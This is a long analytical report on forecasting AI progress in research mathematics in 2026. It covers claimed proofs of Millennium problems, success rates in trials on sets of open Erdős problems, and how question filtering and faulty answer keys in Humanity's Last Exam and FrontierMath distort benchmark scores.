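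On 21 November, a day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Volunteers put the statement of the hypothesis in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Several programs then checked the steps. Two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false argument, assuming that standard set theory is sound. The volunteers ran the checks on an exported copy of the proof so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

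Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. By 29 November, one team had compressed the proof to about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of its original length (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*). James Maynard of Oxford said he was 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct.

Understanding the proof is much further off. Alpöge admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". The number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that a proof and an understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things". Brian Conrad of Stanford thought it outrageous that Alpöge had released a proof he did not fully understand, but Calegari defended Alpöge.

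The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis had been "found and formally verified", but that reaching the human understanding the institute also requires would be arduous. It still referred to "claims" about Navier–Stokes. UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, which relays a BBC report, likewise notes that people have not yet verified OpenAI's solution with the same confidence as the Riemann proof.

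| Result | Announced | Checked by computer | Understood | Accepted by the Clay Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force (OpenAI) | 8 September | Yes, but with less independent confirmation than Riemann | In progress | Not yet |
| Navier–Stokes without an outside force (Alpöge and Buckmaster) | 20 November | Not completely, as a numerical certificate was missing | In progress | Not yet |
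| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge, with Claude) | 20 November | Yes, independently, by 21 November | Not yet, even by Alpöge | Not yet |

### The same proof under different rules

Forecasters therefore need to know which of these stages a question refers to. If the question is whether anyone would prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026, as in the bet between Litt and Schwartz, the computer check is strong enough evidence to answer yes.

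Whether AI will solve the *next* Millennium problem is harder to judge. If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result holds up, the answer is fairly clearly yes. If someone finds a fatal flaw in it, the Riemann hypothesis may become the next problem solved, and a judge would have to decide whether "solved by AI" includes a proof for which a human chose the approach. Riemann could also count as next if the judge goes by when the Clay Institute accepts a solution, because it might accept Riemann first.

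Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) sets a much stricter standard, because the proof must also appear in a peer-reviewed journal. In July 2025 its 16 forecasters gave a median date of July 2036 and a 27.8% chance of a date before 2030. The Riemann proof does not meet this standard, because Alpöge steered the work and, as of early December, no journal had published a complete, human-readable account, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026). OpenAI's agents were arguably more independent, but mathematicians directed them too. Despite the headlines of November 2026, nobody can yet call the 2036 forecast wrong, though it may still prove too cautious.

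The Forecasting Research Institute's question is more generous about AI's role. "Substantially assist" means that a panel of five mathematicians would agree that AI's part was original, important and probably impossible to produce without AI. The Riemann proof should pass that test easily. But the question also requires the Clay Institute to recognise the solution, and its rules have three conditions:

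- A qualifying outlet must publish the solution.
- At least two years must pass after publication.
- Mathematicians around the world must generally accept it.

Mayland read these rules before he answered and realised that for the institute to recognise a solution by the end of 2027, someone would have had to publish it by the end of 2025, so he cut his probability to 2%. If the answer is no, as it almost certainly will be, his Brier score will be 0.0004, even though AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis more than thirteen months before the end of 2027. His 2% reflected the waiting period, and he was bolder than most of the panel about 2030, but a newspaper reader who saw "superforecaster gives AI a 2% chance of solving a Millennium problem by 2027" would have concluded that he thought little of AI's mathematical ability.

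The same rules make the panel's 20% for 2030 easier to defend. The answer is yes only if a qualifying outlet publishes a solution by the end of 2028 and the institute then acts almost immediately. The institute decided on the Poincaré conjecture seven years after publication. A similar delay would put the decision on Riemann in 2033 or later, too late for 2030 but in good time for 2040. Someone who knew every result of 2026 in advance could therefore still reasonably have answered 20%. Mayland suspected that the rules had lowered the other panellists' forecasts.

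Forecasters can't count on the institute to speed up its evaluations. Its president, Martin Bridson, has said that the rules were "drawn up in a pre-AI era", but the December statement defends their principles and calls the unhurried pace of evaluation valuable.

The superforecasters gave a 10% chance of a solution by the end of 2026, and their Brier score depends on what counts as a solution. It is 0.81 if a formally verified proof is enough, but will be 0.01 if the Clay Institute must recognize the solution.

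### P versus NP

After the Riemann proof, speculation turned to P versus NP, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. A completed Sudoku is easy to check but can be hard to find, and most computer scientists believe this difference is real for large puzzles, so that P does not equal NP. Much of modern encryption relies on such a difference. The problem was still unsolved on 27 November, according to The Block's *AI math breakthroughs revive Bitcoin security fears, but practical threat remains unproven* (2026).

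Within about a week, the odds of a resolution before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% on a real-money prediction market, according to a post that Mowshowitz quotes. On the same market, the odds of a resolution by the end of 2026, then 37 days away, were 16%. Mowshowitz called the jump an overreaction, although he also thought 5% had been too low and had no strong opinion about the new odds for 2028.

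A jump of this size does not by itself show that the earlier price was wrong. In a well-calibrated market, up to one in ten events priced at 5% can later reach 50%, because half of those that reach 50% will happen, which accounts for the full 5%.

Moving from 5% to 50% does require strong evidence. A trader must think the week's news was 19 times as likely if someone settles P versus NP before 2028 as it would be otherwise. A trader who thinks the price should have been 15% all along needs a factor of just under 6. As Mowshowitz points out, anyone who had expected a proof of Riemann in 2026 had little reason to change their mind when it came. The traders who moved the price were presumably among the many people the proof surprised.

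They also had more direct evidence. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP does not equal VNP, which settles an algebraic relative of P versus NP. The computer scientist Aaronson writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that researchers have seen this problem as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s. The problem concerns the permanent of a matrix, which is similar to the determinant but apparently much harder to compute. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the matrix. They also seem to avoid a well-known obstacle that blocks many attempts to prove that P does not equal NP.

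The two companies had also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP. That lowered Aaronson's confidence that P does not equal NP from 97% to 95%, and the VP result raised it to 96%. The market was instead about when someone would prove either answer. On that question, Aaronson wondered whether a proof would come tomorrow or in a year and wrote, "Who the hell knows?"

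Traders treated each remaining day of 2026 as about three times as likely to bring a resolution as a day in 2027. They gave a 16% chance for the 37 days left in 2026, and the same daily rate would give about 85% by the end of 2027, much more than the market's price for that date. The difference makes sense if traders suspected that a company already had a proof and was about to publish it.

Rumours supported this suspicion. Aaronson wrote that he was "virtually certain" AI companies were withholding cryptographic "bombshells", according to Axios' *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026). But a company can break a particular kind of encryption without settling P versus NP. A company with a proof too dangerous to publish would also have a reason to keep it secret, which makes a public resolution by the end of December less likely.

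The 16% was therefore probably too high. The case that the price for 2028 was also too high is weaker, because the old figure of 5% was not a sensible starting point after Navier–Stokes, and a bet on a proof written in Lean can now be settled without months of checking. But if the market's rules required recognition by the Clay Institute, a price above 50% would be indefensible, because the two-year wait alone would rule out a yes before 2028.

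## Trials on sets of open problems: how many attempts succeed

Forecasters cannot tell how often AI systems succeed from the famous problems AI solved in 2026 alone, because hardly anyone announces failures. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Terence Tao treats the success rate as part of any claim about AI's ability to do research mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom call the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator" in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

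A few groups have chosen a list of problems first and then reported how AI systems did on all of them. The systems' success rates range from less than 1% to 60%, so a forecaster can't assume that the rate on one list will hold for another.

### Erdős problems listed as open

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misinterpretation", according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. On his site, "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. The OpenAI researchers deleted most of their posts about the claim.

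Anyone who believed the claim would have counted ten new results when there were none. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) later correctly described the work as finding published solutions to ten problems. Finding them was still useful, because mathematicians had wasted effort on Erdős problems that others had already solved.

In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran a much larger trial. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, gave all 700 problems then marked open to Aletheia, a research agent built on the company's Gemini model. Aletheia includes a checker that reads its proofs and rejects those that look wrong. It passed 212 responses. Mathematicians set 12 aside as ambiguous and graded the other 200:

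- 137 were fundamentally flawed.
- 50 were technically correct but did not answer the question Erdős had meant to ask, often because the statement on the website was faulty or Aletheia had misread a term.
- 8 answered the right question, but the solution was already in the literature.
- 5 answered the right question and seemed to be new. Two of these solved the whole problem and three solved a part.

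The success rate depends on what is counted. Of 200 solutions, 63 (31.5%) were correct, but only 5 of the 700 problems on the list (0.7%) yielded something new. Counting only complete solutions, that second rate is 0.3%.

Even 0.7% may be too high. The count of new solutions fell from nine to five as the team searched the literature and consulted outside experts. Feng and colleagues thought it highly plausible that people had found those five earlier and never published them because they seemed unimportant. One of the problems that Aletheia solved independently was a variant of a question from a 2012 selection test for China's Olympiad team. The rate could also be too low, because Aletheia's checker may have rejected some correct proofs among the 488 responses that no person graded.

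None of the five new solutions would have made a research paper on its own. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. The trial is therefore weak evidence about problems that many mathematicians have tried to solve.

Adamczewski and Bloom describe a similar trial in which another group ran a proof-searching agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. It settled nine, or 2.5%, but several of the statements were only parts or variants of a problem. Adamczewski and Bloom count four problems as unambiguously resolved by the agent.

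Tao has also set up a community wiki of AI results on Erdős problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) calls it an "observational register" and contrasts it with trials on a fixed set of problems. People add what they have noticed, so the wiki is useful for looking up a result but not for calculating a success rate.

### First Proof

Using problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published is one way to avoid confusion over what is already known. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (February 2026) posted ten such questions from their own research and kept the answers encrypted. Anyone could work on the questions for a week.

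The organisers did not grade the answers or check how much people had helped the AI systems, so this first batch gives no reliable success rate. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten questions, but its staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful. In *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, siliconreckoner points out that the rules did not allow this.

For the second batch, the organisers ran every test themselves. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, collected ten problems whose contributors had a proof of at most eight pages. They first tried the problems on several public models and kept only ones that those models failed to solve. Between 28 May and 1 June they ran four AI systems with no human help. Thirty mathematicians then graded the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them. (One system produced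 no solution to one problem because of a technical fault.)

Seven of the ten problems were solved by at least one system, allowing for minor revisions, but that figure takes the best of four attempts at each problem. The best single system, ProofCouncil, solved six at about $350 per problem, according to *ProofCouncil* (2026). It calls several commercial models, mainly GPT-5.5 Pro. Given a single prompt, GPT-5.5 Pro alone solved four of the nine problems on which the two can be compared, for about $12 each. ProofCouncil solved two more problems at roughly thirty times the cost.

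The referees found that the systems often wrote out routine steps in great detail and skipped over the hardest ones. Systems did best when a problem resembled published work. Three solved a geometry problem by adapting a proof that the problem's author had published for a similar question. No system made substantial progress on another geometry problem, but one solved a problem about random processes with a new approach that impressed the referees.

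The contributors had also recorded how hard they thought their problems were. Sam Payne and Jidong Wang estimated that a sufficiently advanced AI system would have a 60–70% chance of finding the right construction for their problem and a 40–50% chance of verifying it correctly. If the second figure assumes that the system has already found the construction, the chance of a full solution was 24–35%. ProofCouncil failed on this problem, which is consistent with either reading of the second figure.

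A Scientific American headline gave the results a "C–" (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*). A success rate of 60% is remarkable for research mathematics, but it does not carry over to open problems. Every First Proof problem has a short proof that somebody has already found, whereas an open problem may need a 500-page proof or an idea that nobody will have for decades.

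### 68 hard Erdős problems

FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI released on 1 September 2026, measures something closer to what forecasters want to know. Bloom chose its 68 conjectures, about a tenth of the problems still open on his website, as the most difficult and interesting. A person who solved any of them could expect to publish the solution in a high-level journal. AI systems must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean.

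Each model gets one attempt per problem, and the attempt ends after $300 of computing or 72 hours of work. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, or 3%. The other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none.

Astra also disproved a third conjecture during the run, but this cost $405 at its real prices, and Epoch AI did not count it. OpenAI had not yet published those prices, so Epoch AI metered Astra at an older model's prices, which were about half as high. This let Astra spend more than $500 on each attempt.

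That third conjecture is Problem 1 on Bloom's list, which Erdős posed in 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The powers of two are an example, as every subset of {1, 2, 4, 8} has a different sum. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} also works, and its largest number is smaller. Erdős believed that the largest number in such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra showed that the largest number can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ if n is large enough.

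Epoch AI made further attempts with Astra, most of them with larger budgets. Across all attempts, including the official run, Astra solved five problems at least once. It solved two of them on every attempt (six of six and four of four), Problem 1 on two of four attempts, and the other two on one of three attempts each. It failed all 172 attempts on 56 other problems.

The official run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. All the attempts together produced more solutions but cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 for each of the five problems.

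The 3% may understate Astra's mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean. OpenAI's proof about unit distances was 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet formalised.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems (25%), according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these solutions came from a single OpenAI release in early October. A forecast that took Astra's score to mean each problem had a 3% chance of being solved in the coming year would have proved far too cautious within two months. The score was one model's success rate on one attempt with a small budget, while a year brings better models, larger budgets and many attempts.

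Bloom thought AI had solved about three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before August 2026. That estimate would have misled forecasters in the same direction.

### OpenAI's October manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that they form 372 "families", each of which can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. The figure of 722 is therefore not the number of problems the model solved. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, so Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) gives the total as 719. News reports can also differ because some count manuscripts and others count results.

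OpenAI had posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model, which gives a rough denominator for this release's success rate. Earlier announcements were less informative. The unit distance proof came from tests on "a collection of Erdős problems" of unstated size, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. In August the company published what it called "a selection of ten results". In September it claimed more than 100 solved problems but did not say which ones (International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*).

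Dividing 372 families by 4,000 problems gives about 9%, but this is not a real success rate. The true rate could be higher, because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant and the model may also have solved many easier problems. It could also be lower, because some families report only progress on a problem. Only about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof at the time, and some of the rest may be wrong. The figure also depends on how OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems. Solving 9% of a list full of obscure questions would be much less impressive than solving 9% of Bloom's list.

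The published computing figure is similarly incomplete. OpenAI said that the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, but this excludes failed attempts. If each failed attempt took as long, the total was 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each family of results.

Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment because OpenAI has not released the model or the prompts. The company says nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, thinks people should treat such claims as unverified until others can replicate them (Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*).

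Bloom's list provides a partial check because he fixed it before the release. Astra found five of the 17 solutions for Epoch AI, so others found the remaining twelve. Even if OpenAI's model found all twelve, the list was already public, and the company could have put extra effort into the problems on it.

| Trial | Problems | Solved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, Dec 2025 | 700 Erdős problems marked open | 5 seemingly new, wholly or in part | 0.7% |
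| Proof-searching agent, by Sept 2026 | 353 formal statements of Erdős problems | 9 | 2.5% |
| ProofCouncil, May–June 2026 | 10 solved but unpublished problems | 6 | 60% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, May–June 2026 | 9 of the same problems | 4 | 44% |
| GPT-6 Astra, by Sept 2026 | 68 hard Erdős problems | 2 within the official budget | 3% |
| Anyone, human or AI, by 29 Oct 2026 | The same 68 problems | 17 | 25% |

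### Any problem or a named problem

Suppose that a new model has a 3% chance of solving each of the 68 problems, and that the problems are independent. The chance that it solves none of them is 0.97⁶⁸, or about 13%, so it has an 87% chance of solving at least one and making the news. But the chance that it solves a particular problem named in advance is only 3%.

Suppose that a forecaster has a favourite among the 68 and reads only that AI has solved "a famous Erdős problem". The chance that it is hers is 0.03/0.87, or about 3.4%, so the news should barely change her forecast.

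A headline saying that AI solved at least one open problem barely helps a reader tell whether the success rate is 3% or much higher. In a trial of 68 problems, the chance of at least one solution is 87% at a rate of 3% and 99.9% at a rate of 10%, only 1.14 times as high. A full report would help much more, because exactly two solutions out of 68 are about thirteen times as likely at a rate of 3% as at 10%.

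The chance of solving at least one problem grows with the number tried. A company that tries 4,000 problems, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving each, has a 98% chance of solving at least one. It can therefore announce a solution after almost every such test, even though a forecaster who expects any particular problem to remain unsolved will nearly always be right.

#### Uneven chances

The chance of success varies from problem to problem. Astra's repeated attempts suggest that it was almost certain to solve two of the problems and could not solve most of the others. If the 172 failed attempts had instead each had the same independent chance of success, a chance above about 1.7% would have produced at least one solution more than 95% of the time.

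A headline about a solved problem is more likely when the problems have unequal chances of being solved. If a model is certain to solve two of the problems and cannot solve the other 66, the average chance is still about 3%, but the probability of at least one solution rises to 100%. A forecaster who picks a problem at random still has about a 3% chance of picking one the model solves. If she picks a problem because generations of mathematicians have failed to solve it, her chance may be much lower. It could also be higher, because problems that are hard for people are not always hard for AI.

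#### Problems that fall together

Dependence between problems usually has the opposite effect, making headlines less likely. Seven of Bloom's 68 problems concern Sidon sets, sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. He thinks a single insight could settle all seven, though that would surprise him. If the seven were always either all solved or all left unsolved, there would in effect be only 62 independent problems, and the chance of at least one solution would drop from 87% to 85%.

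A shared dependence on the quality of the next model matters far more. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the next model is strong and has a 6% chance of solving each problem, and a 50% chance that it is weak and solves none. Each problem still has a 3% chance of being solved overall, but the chance of at least one solution falls to about 49%, because a weak model would solve nothing.

News of a solution is then much more informative, because it proves that the model is strong. The forecaster should double her estimate for any other problem from 3% to 6%. In the extreme case, a single breakthrough with a 3% chance would solve every problem on the list. The chance of at least one solution is then also 3%, and any solution means that the named problem has been solved too.

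The 17 solutions found by the end of October suggest that such shared causes played a large role. If each problem had had an independent 3% chance of being solved, the probability of 17 or more solutions would have been less than one in a billion. A forecaster who ignored every headline because headlines cover only successes would also have made a serious mistake. She needed to know how many problems on a list fixed in advance had been solved, and to have some idea of whether a better model had solved them.

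### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis was singled out before it was proved, so choosing problems afterwards cannot explain away the proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky calling it "the singular math result that had been named, in advance" as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Yudkowsky accepts that after earlier results, people could reasonably ask whether AI was just solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it.

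People did name other problems, so some allowance for choice is fair. If AI had settled P versus NP instead, commentators would have pointed out that it was also a famous target. But only six Millennium problems were open at the start of 2026, so choosing among them can multiply the chance of a hit by at most six. Daniel Litt and Matt Schwartz need no such allowance, because they had bet specifically on the Riemann hypothesis almost two years earlier.

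The proof is therefore much stronger evidence than a headline about an unnamed Erdős problem. It favors a 20% forecast that AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 over a 1% forecast by a factor of twenty. It is still a single event, and a forecaster who gave it 1% could have been unlucky. But given the rapid progress on Bloom's list as well, bad luck is a poor explanation for forecasts that put the proof in the 2030s or later.

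Even for a problem named in advance, the number of attempts matters. When Anthropic asked Claude to try the Riemann hypothesis in August, it soon switched to a related question. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the relevant zeros are where Riemann predicted, and Claude raised this to 67.2% after 650 ideas had failed (Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*). James Maynard of Oxford said there was "no pathway" from these approaches to the hypothesis itself. Companies may have made many more attempts before November that they did not announce.

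Repeated attempts at one problem by the same model are far from independent. If they were independent, 68 attempts at one problem would be as likely to produce a success as one attempt at each of 68 problems, given a 3% chance per attempt. Astra's results suggest that repeated attempts help on problems at the edge of a model's ability and achieve little on those beyond it. Between August and November, Anthropic's researchers also had time to improve Claude, and Levent Alpöge supplied an approach that Claude had not used in August.

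The proof is hard to compare with the trials because he contributed to it. FrontierMath Erdős and the second First Proof batch both excluded human guidance, so neither measures how often an expert working with a model succeeds.

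## How the choice of questions and errors in answer keys shape scores

Like the organisers of the second First Proof batch, but on a much larger scale, Phan and colleagues used current AI models to filter the questions for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The filtering made the exam hard, but it also pushed the first scores below what the models could do and probably raised the share of questions with wrong official answers. Both effects can mislead a forecaster who treats a benchmark score as a direct measure of ability.

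### How questions got into Humanity's Last Exam

Contributors had to try each question on leading models before they could submit it. Questions with pictures went to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and text-only questions also went to o1-mini and o1-preview. A question with a short exact answer qualified only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still qualify if one model got it right, because that model might have guessed. Phan and colleagues logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed and went to human reviewers.

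Contributors had good reason to keep trying until the models failed. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper. When a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged contributors to change details such as the number of answer choices. This helps remove lucky guesses, but it can also make a question seem hard when the model was just unlucky. If a model has an independent 50% chance of answering each version of a question correctly, it has an 87.5% chance of failing at least one of three versions.

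### Testing the same model twice

Suppose a model takes 1,000 questions, of which it cannot solve 500 and has a 50% chance on each of the rest. It gets about 250 right, or 25%. The organisers then keep only the 750 or so it got wrong, which are the 500 it cannot solve and about 250 on which it was unlucky.

When the same model takes the filtered test, it gets about half of those 250 questions right and scores about 17% (125/750), although it failed every question on it the first time. Anyone who uses that initial zero as the baseline will mistake the increase for rapid progress, even though the model has not changed.

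The effect depends on how much the model's answers vary between attempts. If its chance on each question were either 0% or 100%, it would score zero again. A stricter filter also shrinks the effect. If the organisers keep only questions that the model fails twice, its next score is 10%, and if they require six failures, it is below 1%. HLE's filter used up to six different models, which have different strengths, so it is not equivalent to six attempts by one model.

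Real models' results vary somewhat from run to run. GPT-5 Pro attempted the 48 private problems in FrontierMath's Tier 4 twice, once through its web app and once through Epoch AI's usual set-up, and solved six each time, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The two runs together solved eight problems, so each run solved two that the other failed. If Epoch AI had kept only the 42 problems that the model failed in the web app, the model would have scored 2/42, or almost 5%, on the other run.

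On HLE, o1's score is the best guide to the size of the effect. o1 had failed every exact-answer question in the filter, and these make up about three-quarters of the exam, yet it scored 8.0% on the current version. Part of that score came from multiple-choice questions, which have at least five options each. A system that guessed on all of them and left the rest blank could score up to 4.8%. GPT-4o, which was also used in the filter, scored only 2.7%, so the filter may have pushed its score below that of a random guesser.

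The filter therefore explains roughly the first eight points. It does not explain the later rise to 38.3%, because o1's published score already came from a second test. However, it can make a new model look better than the models used for filtering. For example, two equally able models, A and B, might each solve 300 of 1,000 questions, with 200 in common. If the organisers filter with A, they remove the 300 questions that A can solve. On the other 700, A scores 0% and B scores 100/700, or 14%. If B comes out a few months after A, the gap looks like progress.

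HLE's results give only weak support for a penalty on the models used in its filter. On the text-only questions, DeepSeek-R1, which was not in the filter, scored 8.5%, barely more than o1's 7.8%. Grok 2 was not in the filter either, and it did worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were. The strongest evidence for a penalty comes from o3-mini, which was also not in the filter and scored 13.4%. But it scored higher than o1 on mathematics (18.6% to 7.4%) and lower on the humanities (5.2% to 8.8%). If the filter had been the main reason for its overall lead, o3-mini should have been ahead in nearly every subject. Most of the lead was probably real, though the filter may have widened it.

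### Wrong answer keys and the highest possible score

An answer key contains an error when the official answer to a question is wrong or ambiguous, so that a correct response gets no credit. If 15% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect system scores about 85%, and a forecast of 90% will fail however able AI becomes. A system that solves a share s of the sound questions scores (1 − e)s, where e is the share of wrong official answers. It can score above 1 − e only if it makes the same mistakes as the people who wrote the questions or has seen the official answers, so a score of 95% on the test with 15% errors would be a reason to check for leaks.

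Filtering out questions that models answer correctly can greatly raise the share with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. Suppose that 3% of the 70,000 attempts on HLE involved a wrong key, and that all of these passed the filter. They would then make up 2,100 of the 13,000 questions that went to reviewers, or 16%. The real figure could be quite different, since one question could account for several attempts.

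The reviewers could catch only some of these errors. The organisers told them they did not have to check a solution that would take more than five minutes to check, and estimated that an average review would take three to five minutes.

Some respondents to the AI Digest survey for 2025 forecast scores above 1.82 on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research tasks, although Epoch AI calculates that 1.82 is the theoretical maximum. From their written reasons, Epoch AI's analyst suspects that they had not considered a maximum. He estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified contain errors, which would put the maximum score at 90–95%. The median forecast of 88% was close to that maximum, but the actual score was 80.9%, too low for errors to be the likely reason it fell short of the forecast.

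### The audits of Humanity's Last Exam

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, tested its agent on HLE's chemistry and biology questions and noticed that many official answers looked wrong, so it had experts examine them. The LessWrong post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* quotes its finding that published research directly contradicted 29% of the answers, with a margin of error of 3.7 points. FutureHouse blamed the question writers' incentives.

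FutureHouse's audit of Humanity's Last Exam covered 321 text-only questions (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). The literature supported about half of the answers, and for about 20% the verdict depended on interpretation. FutureHouse used its own agent alongside the experts, so the judgments about which answers were wrong relied partly on its own product. It later released a smaller set of checked questions (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*).

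The exam's organisers ran their own checks, in which expert reviewers examined two samples of 300 questions and the question writers could reply to objections. After the first round, the organisers removed or revised the kinds of questions that had caused trouble, such as those with open-ended answers. In the second sample, the reviewers disagreed with 15.4% of the official answers. The margin of error for 300 questions is about four points either way, so a perfect system might score from about 80% to 89% on the public exam. Some of the disagreements may also be reviewers' mistakes rather than errors in the answer key.

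In reply to FutureHouse, Phan and colleagues commissioned another review of questions in biology, chemistry and health, which found a disagreement rate of 18%. The rate rose to 25% when one reviewer's objection was enough to count an answer as wrong, a rule they considered close to FutureHouse's method. Much of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 29% may therefore come from how many experts had to object.

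This dispute matters a great deal for judging AI in biology with HLE, but very little for forecasting the total score. If 29% of the 321 answers are wrong, 93 questions have wrong answers, or 3.7% of the exam. If 18% are wrong, the total is 58 questions, or 2.3%.

The general error rate of about 15% matters more. If models get no credit on the flawed questions, the 38.3% on the dashboard in February 2026 corresponds to about 45% of the sound questions. Wrong keys could account for seven of the nearly twelve points by which the score fell short of 50%. The forecasts were still too optimistic, because people were predicting the score on the exam as it stood, but they were less wrong about the models' ability than about the score.

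The organisers expect the best models to approach the maximum score on the original exam, and plan an updated version, HLE-Rolling, for researchers to move to when that happens.

### The correction of FrontierMath

Errors had a much larger effect on FrontierMath. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems in January 2026. One fault was in the program that marked the answers, and fixing it gave several models credit for answers they had already given. On 11 May, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems, and said it believed most of the flags were correct.

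The corrected version came out on 12 June and addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 123 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and removed five. In Tier 4, it corrected twelve of the 50 problems and removed seven. If every error had caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 57% on the old Tiers 1 to 3 and 62% on the old Tier 4. The true ceilings were probably somewhat higher, because some errors may not have changed the answer.

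| Test | Share of questions in doubt | Highest score if none of these can earn credit |
|---|---|---|
| HLE, public questions (organisers) | 15.4% | About 85% |
| HLE, chemistry and biology (FutureHouse) | 29% | 71% |
| HLE, biology, chemistry and health (organisers) | 18% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 5–10% | 90–95% |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 before June 2026 | 43% | 57% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 before June 2026 | 38% | 62% |

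These ceilings affect how we should judge some forecasts from earlier sections. The best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%. That was 71% of the sound problems if no faulty problem earned credit, or 61% if only a third of the problems were unanswerable. The AI Digest respondents who answered after o3 expected roughly 50%, so their forecast counts as too optimistic, but it might have been too cautious if the answer key had been correct.

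Models can stop finding new solutions because the remaining problems have wrong answer keys, which may partly explain a plateau that Epoch AI reported in October 2025. Greg Burnham's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* found that 57% of the problems had been solved at least once in more than a hundred model runs. Thirty-two runs of GPT-5 had added only one problem that no other run had solved. The models' limits were part of the reason, since ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web, solved 14 problems that no other system had. But the share of sound problems in Tiers 1 to 3 was also about 57%. The exact match is probably a coincidence, because models may have got credit on some faulty problems and failed on some sound ones.

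The ceiling also affects the Tier 4 forecasts for 2026. In February, Manifold traders put the chance of a score of 80% or more that year at 13%. Such a score may have been impossible on the uncorrected problems, so traders would have had to foresee that Epoch AI would fix the test to forecast it with confidence.

The repair cannot explain the whole jump that followed. In the spring, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, or 38%. Even if all 18 solutions remained valid and the model could also solve all twelve corrected problems, it would have solved 30 of the 41 private problems that remain, or 73%. The record passed 80% in June, so better models must also have contributed.

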